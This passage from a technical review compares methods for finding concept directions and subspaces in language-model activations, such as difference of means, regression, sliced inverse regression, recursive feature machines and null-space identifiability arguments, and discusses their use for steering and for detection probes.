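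Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters, to score each character on five traits. They then prompted the model with the characters' self-descriptions and recorded activations. Before fitting least squares, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait. Averaging removes the variation among characters who share a score, so the regression no longer whitens by it. If the averages lay exactly on a straight line, the shortest weight vector that fits them would point along that line, just as a difference of means would. They compared their method only with the direction of greatest variance, which doesn't use the scores, so this study also leaves the value of the grades unknown.

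### A large gain without any grades

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Each tweet is labeled with the member's party, so the labels have only two values. At layer 18, a logistic classifier separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945 (0.935 when cross-validated), while the difference of means reached 0.715.

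This gap is bigger than most of the gains that advocates attribute to grades, but it must come entirely from how the classifier weights the coordinates, the same effect that whitening has in least squares. The classifier also had plenty of data, about 46 tweets for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions. So if a regression on ideology scores beat the difference of means by the same margin, that would not show that graded labels help.

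The gap doesn't imply that partisanship occupies several dimensions, although Tam takes it as a sign that it does. The 0.945 comes from projecting onto a single vector. In the two-coordinate example above, the least-squares vector and the covariance vector are far apart even though all the prediction comes from one linear score.

The study also gives a reason not to choose vote scores just because they are graded. A coarse label for the right property can be more useful than a fine one for a related property. Tam notes that a vote score places a politician on an ideological axis but contains no information about how partisans talk, and a language model produces talk.

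### Soft labels from attention

Davarmanesh and colleagues come closest to a clean test of grades. They used 400 prompts, half of which opened with an instruction that evokes the concept. They label prompts without the instruction 0. For prompts with it, they replace the label 1 with a soft label, the sum of the model's attention weights from a chosen token to the words of the instruction. These weights show how much a token draws on each earlier token.

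After steering Llama 3.1 8B towards each concept, they asked it five questions and had GPT-4o judge the replies. With the method for choosing tokens held fixed, the success rates fill three of the four cells in a table of labels against whitening:

| | Not whitened | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-valued labels** | 74.4% (difference of means) | 50.8% |
| **Soft labels** | – | 83.5% |

With two-valued labels, ridge regression was much worse than the difference of means. Soft labels raised ridge regression's success rate by 33 percentage points and put it ahead. The gain was largest for places someone might love (31% to 84%) and for fears (34% to 76%). Moods, where ridge regression already succeeded 96% of the time, did not improve.

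One possible explanation is that adding an instruction shifts the activations in ways unrelated to the concept, for example by moving every later token to a new position. Any such shift predicts a two-valued label perfectly, and a regression with fewer examples than dimensions can weight it heavily. But the shift cannot predict how much the attention varies from one prompt to another.

The empty cell should hold the covariance vector c, computed with soft labels. Davarmanesh and colleagues say that the difference of means, as written, does not readily accept soft labels, but c extends it naturally to them and takes one line of code. If c scored well above 84%, the best method would be to use the grades without whitening. If c scored near 74%, grades would help only by fixing a problem that regression has and the difference of means doesn't.

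Part of the 33-point gain may come from differences other than the labels. The researchers searched over several penalties, so the regressions on the two kinds of labels may have used different values of λ and therefore different amounts of whitening. They also tried ten steering strengths with soft labels but only six with two-valued labels, and counted the best reply to each question. When they used the same range of steering strengths for both with their nonlinear estimator, soft labels still did better in every class of concept except moods.

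The results were mixed in larger models. With the nonlinear estimator and the original amount of data, soft labels raised the success rate from 75% to 83% in Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 83% to 73% in Llama 3.1 70B. With three times as much data, soft labels did better in Llama 3.3 (86% versus 72%) and about equally well in Llama 3.1 (84% versus 83%).

It is also unclear how far the result carries over to entropy or harmfulness. Half of the soft labels are exactly zero, and the rest measure how strongly the model followed an instruction. Much of the benefit may come from no longer counting prompts as full positives when the model mostly ignored the instruction. Deleting those prompts and keeping binary labels might give much of the same benefit. With harmfulness ratings, by contrast, every answer has a meaningful grade.

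### When a good fit does not steer

The standard objection to regression is that it optimises prediction, and a vector that predicts a score well may have little effect when added to the activations. The evidence for this is solid, but some of it is not specific to regression.

In the experiments on political ideology, heads in two regions of Llama 2 predicted the scores. Steering the heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.54 between steering strength and slant, while steering those in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.02. Both used the same labels and estimator, so neither grades nor whitening can explain the difference. The late heads contain information about ideology, but changing them happens too late to affect what the model writes. A difference of means taken from those heads might well fail too, as one did in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* when it did not align with the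 model's output layer.

The classifier was most accurate at the final layer, but Tam steered the model at layer 18 because a change at the final layer has no later layers to pass through. The results were still uneven. Steering left and steering right produced opposite stances on Medicare for All, but both produced arguments against repealing Obamacare.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) directly compared a regression with a difference of means. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and, after every sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Each label was the average of the eleven possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, then divided by 10. They fitted penalised linear regressions to activations from 2,500 stories, recorded while the model read each story without being asked about emotions.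 On held-out stories, the typical error was 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the regression weights did nothing as steering vectors when added at a single layer. The change was visible at that layer but vanished a few layers later, which they attribute to later layers correcting it. Adding vectors at seven consecutive layers made the steering work. The difference of means worked at a single layer and had less effect on other emotions, but its largest effect on the intended emotion was smaller than that of the regression weights.

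This favours the difference of means, but it isn't evidence against graded labels. The two methods differ in their labels, in whitening and in the number of layers steered, and the number of layers could account for the regression's larger maximum effect. Running the covariance vector at one layer would separate the effect of the labels from that of whitening. If that vector persisted to the output, whitening would probably be the cause of the difference.

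The effect of steering also depends on the kind of output. When Frising and Balcells asked their model to choose the five of ten statements about sociability that best described it, steering along the extraversion vector reliably shifted its choices. In open-ended writing, the same approach had little effect, and extra context in the prompt could override it. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered along directions fitted to the DW-NOMINATE scores and found that they carried over well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating how people vote.

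The case for regression is good in monitoring, where the whole purpose is to predict the score. Under some conditions, regression also finds the right direction when the score depends nonlinearly on the activation. For steering, Beaglehole and colleagues fitted vectors to star ratings, and these vectors produced reviews at intermediate levels. Researchers can also drop the whitening and still use the grades. Kim and colleagues chose λ by how well the regression predicted held-out scores, but a researcher who wants to steer could instead try several values on held-out prompts and keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most for a given loss of fluency.

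## The case for fitting a subspace instead of one direction

The difference of means and regression on the score both produce a single vector v, and both work best when the score rises steadily with the projection v·h. This condition can fail in two ways.

A score can depend on several projections. Suppose a judge rates an answer as harmful only if it is both malicious and specific enough to act on, and the network represents malice along one axis and specificity along another. A vague threat and a detailed soup recipe both get low ratings. Any vector that mixes the two axes gives a very detailed soup recipe the same projection as some moderately detailed, moderately malicious answer that the judge would rate higher, so no single projection can reproduce the ratings.

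A score can also depend on one projection without rising steadily along it. Suppose an axis runs from left-wing to right-wing text and the score measures how partisan a text is, so it is high at both ends and low in the middle. If the two sides balance, the covariance between the activations and the score is zero. The covariance vector, least squares and the difference of means then all fail to find the axis, even though it completely determines the score.

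In both cases, we want to estimate a subspace spanned by k directions, such that the score depends on h only through its projections onto them. Statisticians call the smallest such subspace the central subspace. It has two dimensions in the soup example and one in the partisanship example. Refusal is the usual candidate for a concept with several dimensions in language models, and Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, looks for a way to extract its subspace with less computation.

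### Sliced inverse regression

Ordinary regression predicts the score from the activation. In 1991, the statistician Ker-Chau Li proposed the reverse: tracking how the average activation changes as the score rises. Li's method, sliced inverse regression (SIR), has four steps.

1. Sort the examples by score and cut them into H slices, usually of about equal size.
2. Average the activations in each slice. Call the averages m₁ to m_H, and let p₁ to p_H be the shares of the examples in each slice.
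3. Compute the covariance of the slice means, Γ = p₁(m₁ − h̄)(m₁ − h̄)ᵀ + … + p_H(m_H − h̄)(m_H − h̄)ᵀ.
4. Solve Γv = κΣv and keep the vectors v with the largest values of κ.

The number κ is the share of the variance along v that lies between slices. It is 0 if every slice has the same average along v, and 1 if all the examples within each slice have the same projection onto v. If the distribution of the activations meets a certain condition, every v with κ above 0 lies in the central subspace.

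The weighted deviations of the slice means add up to zero, so at most H − 1 directions can have a κ above 0. Two slices therefore give one direction. In that case Γ = p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where δ is the difference of means, and the solution is Σ⁻¹δ, Fisher's discriminant. Splitting the scores into two groups is thus the coarsest version of SIR. Without whitening, the problem becomes Γv = κv, which gives the principal components of the slice means. With two slices, this is the difference of means.

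Extra slices can let SIR find a second direction, as the example of five harmfulness ratings shows. There, the first coordinate equalled the rating, and the second was 4 for answers rated 5 and 0 for the rest. Suppose there are many answers at each rating, scattered around these positions with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. With one slice per rating, SIR finds a direction at 50 degrees to the first axis with κ = 0.80, and another at right angles to it with κ = 0.40. The second κ is above zero because the average positions for the five ratings don't lie on a straight line. If they did, it would be zero and one direction would be enough.

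SIR uses only the order of the scores, so stretching the scale between 4 and 5 doesn't change the estimate as long as the slices stay the same. Unlike least squares, it doesn't assume that the scores are evenly spaced. Many graded labels also take so few values that each value can be its own slice. A judge's scale has five values, and the semantic entropy of five sampled answers can take only seven.

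With fewer examples than dimensions, SIR needs a penalty, just as regression does. Without one, it can usually find a vector along which each slice collapses to a single point, which makes κ = 1 on the training data uninformative. SIR also fails on the partisanship example, because strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing texts fall in the same slice and average out to the centre, so all the slice means coincide.

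### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM) can find such an axis because it first fits a nonlinear predictor and then measures which directions the prediction depends on. Beaglehole and colleagues use the following version at each layer of a language model.

1. Start with a d × d matrix M equal to the identity.
2. Define the similarity of two activations as K(h, h′) = exp(−√((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) / L). It is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth L.
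3. Fit kernel ridge regression. The predictor is f(h) = α₁K(h, h₁) + … + αₙK(h, hₙ), a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The weights are α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is now the matrix of similarities between training examples and y is the list of their scores.
4. Compute the gradient ∇f at every training example and average the matrices ∇f∇fᵀ. This average is the average gradient outer product (AGOP).
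5. Replace M by the AGOP and return to step 2. After several rounds (eight in these experiments), take the top eigenvectors of M as the concept vectors.

Replacing M changes which activations count as similar. Under the new M, two activations are far apart if they differ in a direction that strongly affects the prediction, but their distance is close to zero if they differ only in a direction that does not affect it. The next fit can then concentrate on the directions that mattered in the last one.

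The average gradient outer product (AGOP) uses outer products because gradients can cancel when averaged. If partisanship is x², where x is the position on the left-right axis, the gradient is 2x, which is positive on the right and negative on the left. The gradient averages to zero, but its square does not, so the axis appears in the AGOP.

However, the axis doesn't work as a steering vector for partisanship, because adding it to an activation makes right-wing text more partisan and left-wing text less so. The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary. Beaglehole and colleagues choose each eigenvector's sign so that projections onto it correlate positively with the labels, but that doesn't work in this example because the correlation is zero.

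The method comes from a theory about neural networks. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that training makes each layer's weight matrix W satisfy WᵀW ∝ AGOP, where the AGOP is taken with respect to the layer's input. In networks trained to recognise attributes of faces, such as smiling, the correlations between WᵀW and the AGOP were at least 0.97 at the first layer. RFMs apply the same reweighting to kernel methods, which otherwise measure similarity in a fixed way.

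### When the predictor is linear

For a linear predictor a + w·h, the gradient is w everywhere. The AGOP is therefore wwᵀ, and its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is w, up to scale. So for a single score, the AGOP can give a second direction only if the fitted predictor is nonlinear.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the repeated rounds in the linear case. Each round fits a ridge regression and then rescales the activations so that the next round's penalty is smaller for directions the predictor already uses. The main results assume that the predictor has several outputs and that the activations vary equally in all directions. With unlimited data, the first update finds the right subspace exactly, and later updates only change the weights of directions within it. With n examples,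 the error in the learned matrix is of order √(d/n) and does not accumulate over rounds, even though every round reuses the same data.

On any fixed dataset, the rounds converge to the predictor that minimises half the mean squared error plus a penalty that favours few dimensions. For one score, the part of this penalty that depends on w is λ√(|w|² + ε), where ε is a small constant. Setting the gradient to zero gives

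w = (Σ + λ′I)⁻¹c, with λ′ = λ/√(|w|² + ε).

With a single graded score, a linear RFM produces an ordinary ridge vector with a different penalty, so the result lies between least squares and the covariance vector. To get more than that from an RFM, researchers need the nonlinear kernel or several scores.

### Steering with only the top eigenvector

The results here are from the 2025 preprint by Beaglehole and colleagues. A later version appeared in *Science* in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. In the preprint's steering experiments, the researchers add only the top eigenvector at each layer, so the experiments can show that a nonlinear fit finds a better single vector, but they don't test whether one vector is too few.

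The experiment with graded labels used Amazon reviews. Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to rate each review out of 5, and fitted an RFM to predict the reviewer's actual star rating from the activations. They then asked the models to review average versions of 100 items while adding the resulting vectors at different strengths. The ratings moved through the range from lowest to highest, but the preprint does not compare the RFM with a difference of means or a linear regression on the same stars.

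The preprint compares estimators on translating Python programs into JavaScript, though with binary labels. GPT-4o rated RFM's translations higher than those from the two regressions that had beaten the difference of means, and principal component analysis produced no valid translations. To check these ratings, the researchers ran 15 programs that had received full marks. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other did so after they removed an extra brace.

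RFM also seemed to find more specific vectors in a test with two people called Newton, though the test used only a handful of prompts. The researchers fitted vectors to Wikipedia sentences about Isaac Newton, the physicist, and Cam Newton, the American football player. They then steered the model towards the football player and asked what Newton was known for. The RFM vector produced an account of a quarterback's career, while the regression vector produced the laws of motion and a claim that Newton had invented baseball in 1876.

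Larger comparisons show a smaller advantage. Hsu and colleagues, who include three of the developers of RFMs, steered four models on 11 tasks, such as writing in C++ or shifting a text's sentiment. With one fixed strength per task, accuracy averaged 66% for RFM vectors, 67% for the difference of means and 68% for logistic regression. They then trained a second vector at each layer and used its dot product with the activation to set the strength at each token. This raised the averages to 79% for RFM and 76% for the other two, so varying the strength mattered much more than the choice of estimator.

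Davarmanesh and colleagues also used an RFM as the nonlinear estimator in their experiments on 512 concepts. With two-valued labels and tokens chosen by attention, it succeeded on 78% of concepts, about 4 percentage points more than the difference of means and 27 more than ridge regression. With soft labels, it succeeded on more than 90%, but its lead over ridge regression shrank by more than half. This suggests that some of the kernel's benefit with two-valued labels came from being less sensitive to poor labels.

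### Detection with one direction or several

Beaglehole and colleagues use several directions for detection. They fit a predictor at each layer and project the activations onto its concept vectors. A second predictor, either linear or an RFM, then combines the projections from all layers into one decision. On HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up answers, accuracy was 93.8% with RFMs at both stages and 92.9% with linear regression at both stages.

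The preprint also reports results for an intermediate version, which takes one RFM direction per layer and combines the layers linearly. The table compares all three on Llama 3.1 8B by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that raise an alarm). HaluEval and FAVA test for hallucinations, AgentHarm for harmful requests, ToxicChat for toxic messages and TruthGen for false statements. The number of RFM directions per layer is in brackets.

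| Benchmark | Linear at both stages | RFM directions (1), combined linearly | RFM directions, combined by an RFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.939 (2) |
| HaluEval, general questions | 0.711 | 0.721 | 0.720 (2) |
| FAVA | 0.620 | 0.652 | 0.652 (3) |
| AgentHarm | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.689 (2) |
| ToxicChat | 0.687 | 0.645 | 0.722 (1) |
| TruthGen | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.870 (2) |

Extra directions bring no clear gain in any of the five rows that use them. The largest improvement is 0.001, and on AgentHarm the version with two directions is much worse. But the last two columns also differ in how they combine the layers. On ToxicChat both versions use one direction per layer and still differ by 0.077, so the combining step alone can have an effect as large as most of the differences in the table. A fair test would vary the number of directions and keep the second predictor fixed.

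RFM's margins over linear regression are mostly small too. On FAVA, the standard deviation across random splits is about 0.05, which is larger than RFM's margin. With only the best single layer, linear regression slightly outperformed RFM on HaluEval (92.0% accuracy against 91.6%) and outperformed it on ToxicChat in all three models tested. The exception is AgentHarm with Llama 3.3 70B, where RFM had a large margin, with an F1 score of 0.850 against 0.669 for linear regression.

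All of these benchmarks have yes-or-no labels. A subspace should be more likely to help with graded labels, because it takes at least three score values to show that the average activations at each score follow a curve instead of a straight line.

### A subspace from several related scores

A linear method can also find a subspace if several scores depend on the same few coordinates. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for the setting where a language model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt. In the paper's model, each task t has its own weight vector w_t, but all the weight vectors lie in one r-dimensional subspace. The covariance vector for task t is c_t = Σw_t, so whitening it recovers w_t. The whitened covariance vectors span the subspace if the tasks vary in all r dimensions.

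With graded labels, a researcher can fit a subspace by running one least-squares regression per score and taking the span of the fitted vectors. The scores might be a judge's separate ratings of the same answers for violence, fraud and privacy. With noisy data the vectors will span as many dimensions as there are scores, so the researcher has to keep only the directions that account for most of the variation among the vectors.

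Pooling the tasks before fitting can make the subspace impossible to recover. If a feature raises the label in one task and lowers it in another, the tasks' covariance vectors cancel. Tang and colleagues show that when the weights average to zero across tasks, the pooled covariance is zero and cannot identify the subspace. The same could happen with a single overall rating that combines several kinds of harm, if some of them move the activations in opposite directions.

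They tested whether a model uses such a subspace. They gave Llama 3 8B some prompts with consistent examples of a factual relation and others with inconsistent examples, then copied part of the activation from a run with consistent examples into a run with inconsistent ones. Copying only the part in a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying everything outside the subspace restored none of it, and using random subspaces of the same size had little effect. Copying the part in the subspace from a prompt about a different relation shifted the answers towards that relation.

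This is better evidence for a subspace than a gain in detection would be, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect. But the 70 or so dimensions serve a family of relations, so a single property with one graded score might need only one.

### Extra directions can pick up nuisance variation

The usual objection to a subspace is that each added direction is another chance to fit something other than the concept. AGOP does not prevent this, because it measures whatever the predictor depends on. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell trucks from planes in photographs with a small star in the corner, gold for trucks and black for planes. The network relied on the star alone. They also trained a network to detect lipstick, which reached 91% accuracy. Replacing everyone's lips with the same person's lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, but replacing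 the eyes lowered it by 27. The AGOP showed this reliance on the eyes, which is useful for diagnosing a classifier, but a researcher who used its top eigenvector as the lipstick direction would get a direction for eyes instead.

A difference of means would also pick up the star, so this part of the objection applies to every estimator. A subspace has the further problem that it can pick up irrelevant properties that vary along the scale without rising or falling overall. Suppose the first coordinate equals the harmfulness rating, as before, but the second measures length. Answers rated 3 are long and full of caveats, so their average length coordinate is 2, while it is 0 at every other rating. The covariance vector gives answers rated 3 a weight of zero and ignores length. SIR with five slices finds length as a second direction, with κ = 0.39 if the scatter has variance 1. Steering along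 this direction would only make answers longer or shorter. In the earlier example, the second direction had κ = 0.40 but came from a real difference in what the worst answers contained, so the size of κ cannot distinguish the two cases.

The difference of means also tilts towards length in this example, by 15 degrees when the high group contains ratings of 3 and above. But the researcher gets one slightly wrong vector instead of a separate direction that looks like part of the concept.

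Testing on held-out examples removes directions that fit only sampling noise. It doesn't remove a direction that tracks answer length if the held-out answers come from the same source as the training answers, because length predicts the rating there too. Significance tests are no stricter. In Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's results on word embeddings, components that added almost nothing to the prediction were highly significant.

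Defenders of subspaces can reply that a good subspace reduces nuisance variation. Tang and colleagues split a ridge regression's prediction into a part that uses the concept coordinates and a part that leaks in from the nuisance coordinates. Even if the two sets of coordinates are uncorrelated in the population, they will be slightly correlated in a finite sample, so the regression gives the nuisance coordinates some weight. The leak is larger if they are also correlated in the population. Restricting the regression to the concept subspace prevents the leak, because changes outside the subspace then have no effect on the prediction.

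The reply works only if the subspace is right, and a subspace fitted to the same confounded ratings will already include the confounder. It would be safer to fit the subspace to other scores with different confounders, or to check it by intervention. For example, a researcher could copy only the second direction from one run to another and see whether harmfulness changes or just length. However, Tang and colleagues caution that changing a subspace can steer a model's behaviour even when the original computation did not use that subspace.

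## The case that behaviour cannot single out a direction

Defenders of the difference of means, regression and subspaces all assume there is a right direction or subspace to find, and they often judge a candidate by whether steering with it works. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this test cannot pick out one vector, because many vectors change a model's outputs in the same way. If so, the fact that a vector makes a model more honest does not show that it is the model's representation of honesty.

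### The null-space argument

Suppose a researcher adds αv to the activation h at one layer. The later layers, F for short, turn the result into logits, which are the model's raw scores for each possible next token. Venkatesh and Kurapath call two steering vectors v and v′ observationally equivalent if

F(h + αv) = F(h + αv′)

for every prompt and every strength α. They count v and 2v as the same direction, because doubling the vector does the same as doubling α.

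Their proof replaces F with a linear approximation. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes as each coordinate of h changes. For small α,

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJv.

The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, which are the changes to h that leave every logit where it was. For any such vector,

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same linearised effect. If the null space contains anything besides zero, it contains a whole line, and infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. For example, if activations have three coordinates and the logits depend only on the first two, then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2) do the same thing, though the angle between them is 63 degrees.

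The proof's stated assumptions are that the functions involved are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough for different levels of the trait to produce different activations, and that J is not zero, so steering can have some effect. These assumptions are mild, but they don't guarantee that J has rank below d, which the conclusion also requires. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3.1, and only 4,096 columns, so its shape doesn't force it to have a null space.

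Venkatesh and Kurapath appeal instead to evidence that large networks have a low effective rank, which means that most directions have little effect on the output. But a small effect grows with the amount added. If a direction moves the logits a hundredth as much as v does, adding one unit of it is hard to notice, but adding a hundred is not. So the vectors nearly equivalent to v fill a bounded region around it, and one has to measure how far that region extends.

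The same vector must also lie in the null space of J for every prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the effective rank at 57 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the null spaces for different prompts were unrelated, 72 prompts would leave no vector common to all of them, since 72 × 57 is more than 4,096. They reply that the common null space depends on the model's weights, so adding prompts doesn't shrink it. Stacking the Jacobians for many prompts and computing the rank would settle this. Their figure of 57 instead comes from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, which measures where activations vary, not what the later layers respond to. Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so this method would report a null space of at least 3,897 dimensions even if the later layers responded to every direction.

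### Did the added vectors matter, and did steering work?

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B at the middle layer, testing five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional email about the quarter's results and a request for a text to a friend about them. They took the difference of means as v and used existing text classifiers to score the outputs from 0 to 1.

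They then drew random unit vectors at right angles to v and compared steering with v to steering with v plus one of these vectors on 100 new prompts. They measured the difference using Cohen's effect size, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average effect size was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Chance would produce about the same result, since two independent sets of 100 scores from the same distribution differ by an average absolute effect size of 0.11.

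The added vectors may have made no visible difference because they were too short. Each had length 1, while v kept its natural length, which Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report. The addition turns v by 45 degrees if v has length 1, by 18 degrees if it has length 3, and by only 6 degrees if it has length 10. They repeated the comparison at strengths up to 3, but α multiplies both v and the added vector, so the angle stays the same.

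A vector perpendicular to v also need not be in the null space. In the three-coordinate example, (0, 1, 0) is perpendicular to (1, 0, 0) and still changes the logits. When Venkatesh and Kurapath scaled the perpendicular vectors to the length of v, these shifted the logits 54% to 105% as much as v did, whereas a null-space vector would not shift them at all. They describe these shifts as changing many logits without pushing any trait consistently one way. This is plausible, but it replaces the claim that the outputs are identical with the weaker claim that many vectors have the same effect on the average score for one trait.

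The weaker claim, that behaviour doesn't determine which vector a researcher must add, holds for almost any model. Adding a small vector v to a d-dimensional activation changes the average trait score by approximately g·v, where g is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation. All small vectors with the same dot product with g therefore have the same effect, which leaves d − 1 dimensions free. But measuring the effects of enough different vectors determines g, so behaviour does single out the direction that raises the score most for a given length.

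The other main experiment compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 across the ten combinations of trait and model, yet no effect size was above about 0.25. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as direct evidence that vectors from independent methods can be equivalent. Even if both vectors steered the model, they could have done so through a single direction g, since two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 can each have a cosine of 0.48 with g.

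But two vectors that had no effect would also look equivalent. The paper shows scores with and without steering only in a plot, and gives no effect size for steering. The principal components suggest that the effect was small. A principal component has no natural sign, so the software could have returned its negative, which would have had the opposite effect on the score. If the signs were arbitrary and both vectors had sizeable effects, they should have pushed the score in opposite directions in about half of the ten cases. They agreed in all ten, which would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times. Three of the cosines are negative, so the researchers evidently did not flip the components to match the difference of means. More likely, neither vector moved the scores much.

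Where steering clearly works, the choice of vector matters. In Im and Li's tests, for example, the difference of means steered much better than principal components.

### Identifiable from behaviour or from data

"Identifiable" has two meanings here. It can mean that the model's output behaviour determines which vector to add, or that the joint distribution of activations and scores determines a direction.

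In Venkatesh and Kurapath's statistical version of the argument, an observer sees the logits of a steered model and has to infer which vector someone added. If J has a null space shared by all prompts, no amount of data can identify the vector, because equivalent vectors produce the same logits. But people who estimate concept directions can see the activations. With unlimited data, everyone who computes the covariance vector c = Cov(h, y) gets the same answer, and the formula doesn't involve J. Adding a null-space vector to c gives a vector that steers equally well but is no longer the covariance between activations and scores.

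In the paper's setting, the researcher can observe activations at one layer, and under its verbal definition two vectors are equivalent only if they have the same observable effects. By that definition, v and v + v₀ are not equivalent, because they shift the activations differently. The formula does not capture this difference because it compares only the outputs.

Data can also leave a direction undetermined, but for a different reason. If activations never vary along some vector u, then Σu = 0, so the weight vectors w and w + u make equally good predictions and least squares has no unique solution. The low-dimensional covariance that Venkatesh and Kurapath measured can cause this problem. It does not leave the difference of means or the covariance vector undetermined, because both are weighted sums of centred activations and so lie in the space in which activations vary. Ridge regression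 also has a unique solution for any positive λ.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, activations can determine concept directions even without labels. The paper assumes that activations are linear in a set of underlying concepts, so each concept has a direction. Its method takes pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in every concept, and subtracts one text's activations from the other's. A linear encoder and decoder then learn to rebuild these differences using as few non-zero numbers as possible.

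Suppose that only language and gender vary, along directions a and b. Pairs that differ only in language give differences along a, and pairs that differ only in gender give differences along b. A decoder that used a + b and a − b could also rebuild every difference, but it would need two numbers for a pair that differs only in language. The decoder needs the fewest numbers only when it uses a and b themselves, in either order and at any length. The proof requires the directions of the varying concepts to be linearly independent, and the data to include changes in each concept while any other stays fixed.

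Joshi and colleagues measured how well the concepts their method recovered from Gemma 2 2B correlated with the true ones. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, the average correlation was 0.90 for their method, 0.77 for a linear probe with access to the labels, and at most 0.58 for ordinary sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activations themselves instead of the differences between them. The probe did better on all four real-world datasets, for instance by 0.90 to 0.62 on refusal, partly because the measure compares each method's output with the labels, which the probe learned from. Still, the results suggest that someone who has labels should use them rather than rely on sparsity alone.

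Even if unlimited data would determine a direction uniquely, an estimate from a small sample may be unstable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) describes a way to check this, using pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. One splits the topics at random into two halves, computes a difference of means from each half, and measures how well the two vectors agree. Because no topic appears in both halves, shared topics can't inflate the agreement. High probe accuracy doesn't show that the direction is stable, because two quite different vectors can predict sentiment equally well.

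A unique answer can still be wrong. For example, whether least squares recovers a direction in the central subspace depends on how the activations are distributed.

### One vector with different effects

Practitioners often find that one vector steers the model on some inputs and fails on others, the reverse of the problem that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They still assume that each concept has a fixed direction, but not that the directions of independent concepts are perpendicular. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular. If a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and pushing along one also moves others.

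For each input, Gao and colleagues consider the vector from its current activation to one that would fluently express the target concept. This vector is the axis of a cylinder around the input. It is the sum of contributions from many concepts, and the parts of those contributions perpendicular to the axis cancel out. A steering vector averaged over many texts will rarely lie exactly along the axis for a given input. They hypothesise that its success depends on its perpendicular component, and in particular on where that component points in the normal plane, which is the plane perpendicular to the axis. In some sectors of this plane, which they call sensitive, the perpendicular component favours the target concept. In other sectors, other concepts outweigh the target, which then appears only under stronger steering or not at all.

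They prove that one can predict the size of the sideways part from the axis and the steering vector, but not whether that part falls in a sensitive sector. This is because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis. Suppose that, in two dimensions, formality points along (1, 0), warmth along (0, 1) and politeness along (0.71, 0.71). A difference of (1, 1) could then be one unit each of formality and warmth, or 1.41 units of politeness.

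Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. To map the surroundings of an input, they optimised steering vectors of 20 maximum lengths towards a target sentence and used the main directions among them to set up the cylinder. They then tried vectors all around the axis. Some sectors favoured the target at every steering strength, and others consistently resisted it.

The evidence from ordinary steering vectors is weaker. Shrinking the sideways part made the target concept appear only at higher strengths and kept the text coherent for longer, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also shortened the whole vector, which could produce both effects by itself. Gao and colleagues also compared pairs of inputs and found that pairs with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). This fits their theorem, but any other source of variation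 between inputs could produce the same result, including noise in the language model that judged the outputs.

Gao (2026) concludes in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* that aggregate trends are reliable but outcomes on single inputs are not. This may be too pessimistic about single inputs. The theorem rules out predicting their outcomes from the axis and the steering vector alone, but the activation contains more information. Hsu and colleagues, for example, steered more accurately when they used the activation to set the strength at each token.

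If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the null-space argument. In the linear approximation, a vector can affect two inputs differently only if J differs between them, and the more J varies, the fewer vectors can be in its null space for every input. The covariance vector is still well defined under the hypothesis, since an average over inputs exists even if it matches none of them exactly, but there is a reason to expect that average to fail on some inputs.

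### Ways to make the answer unique

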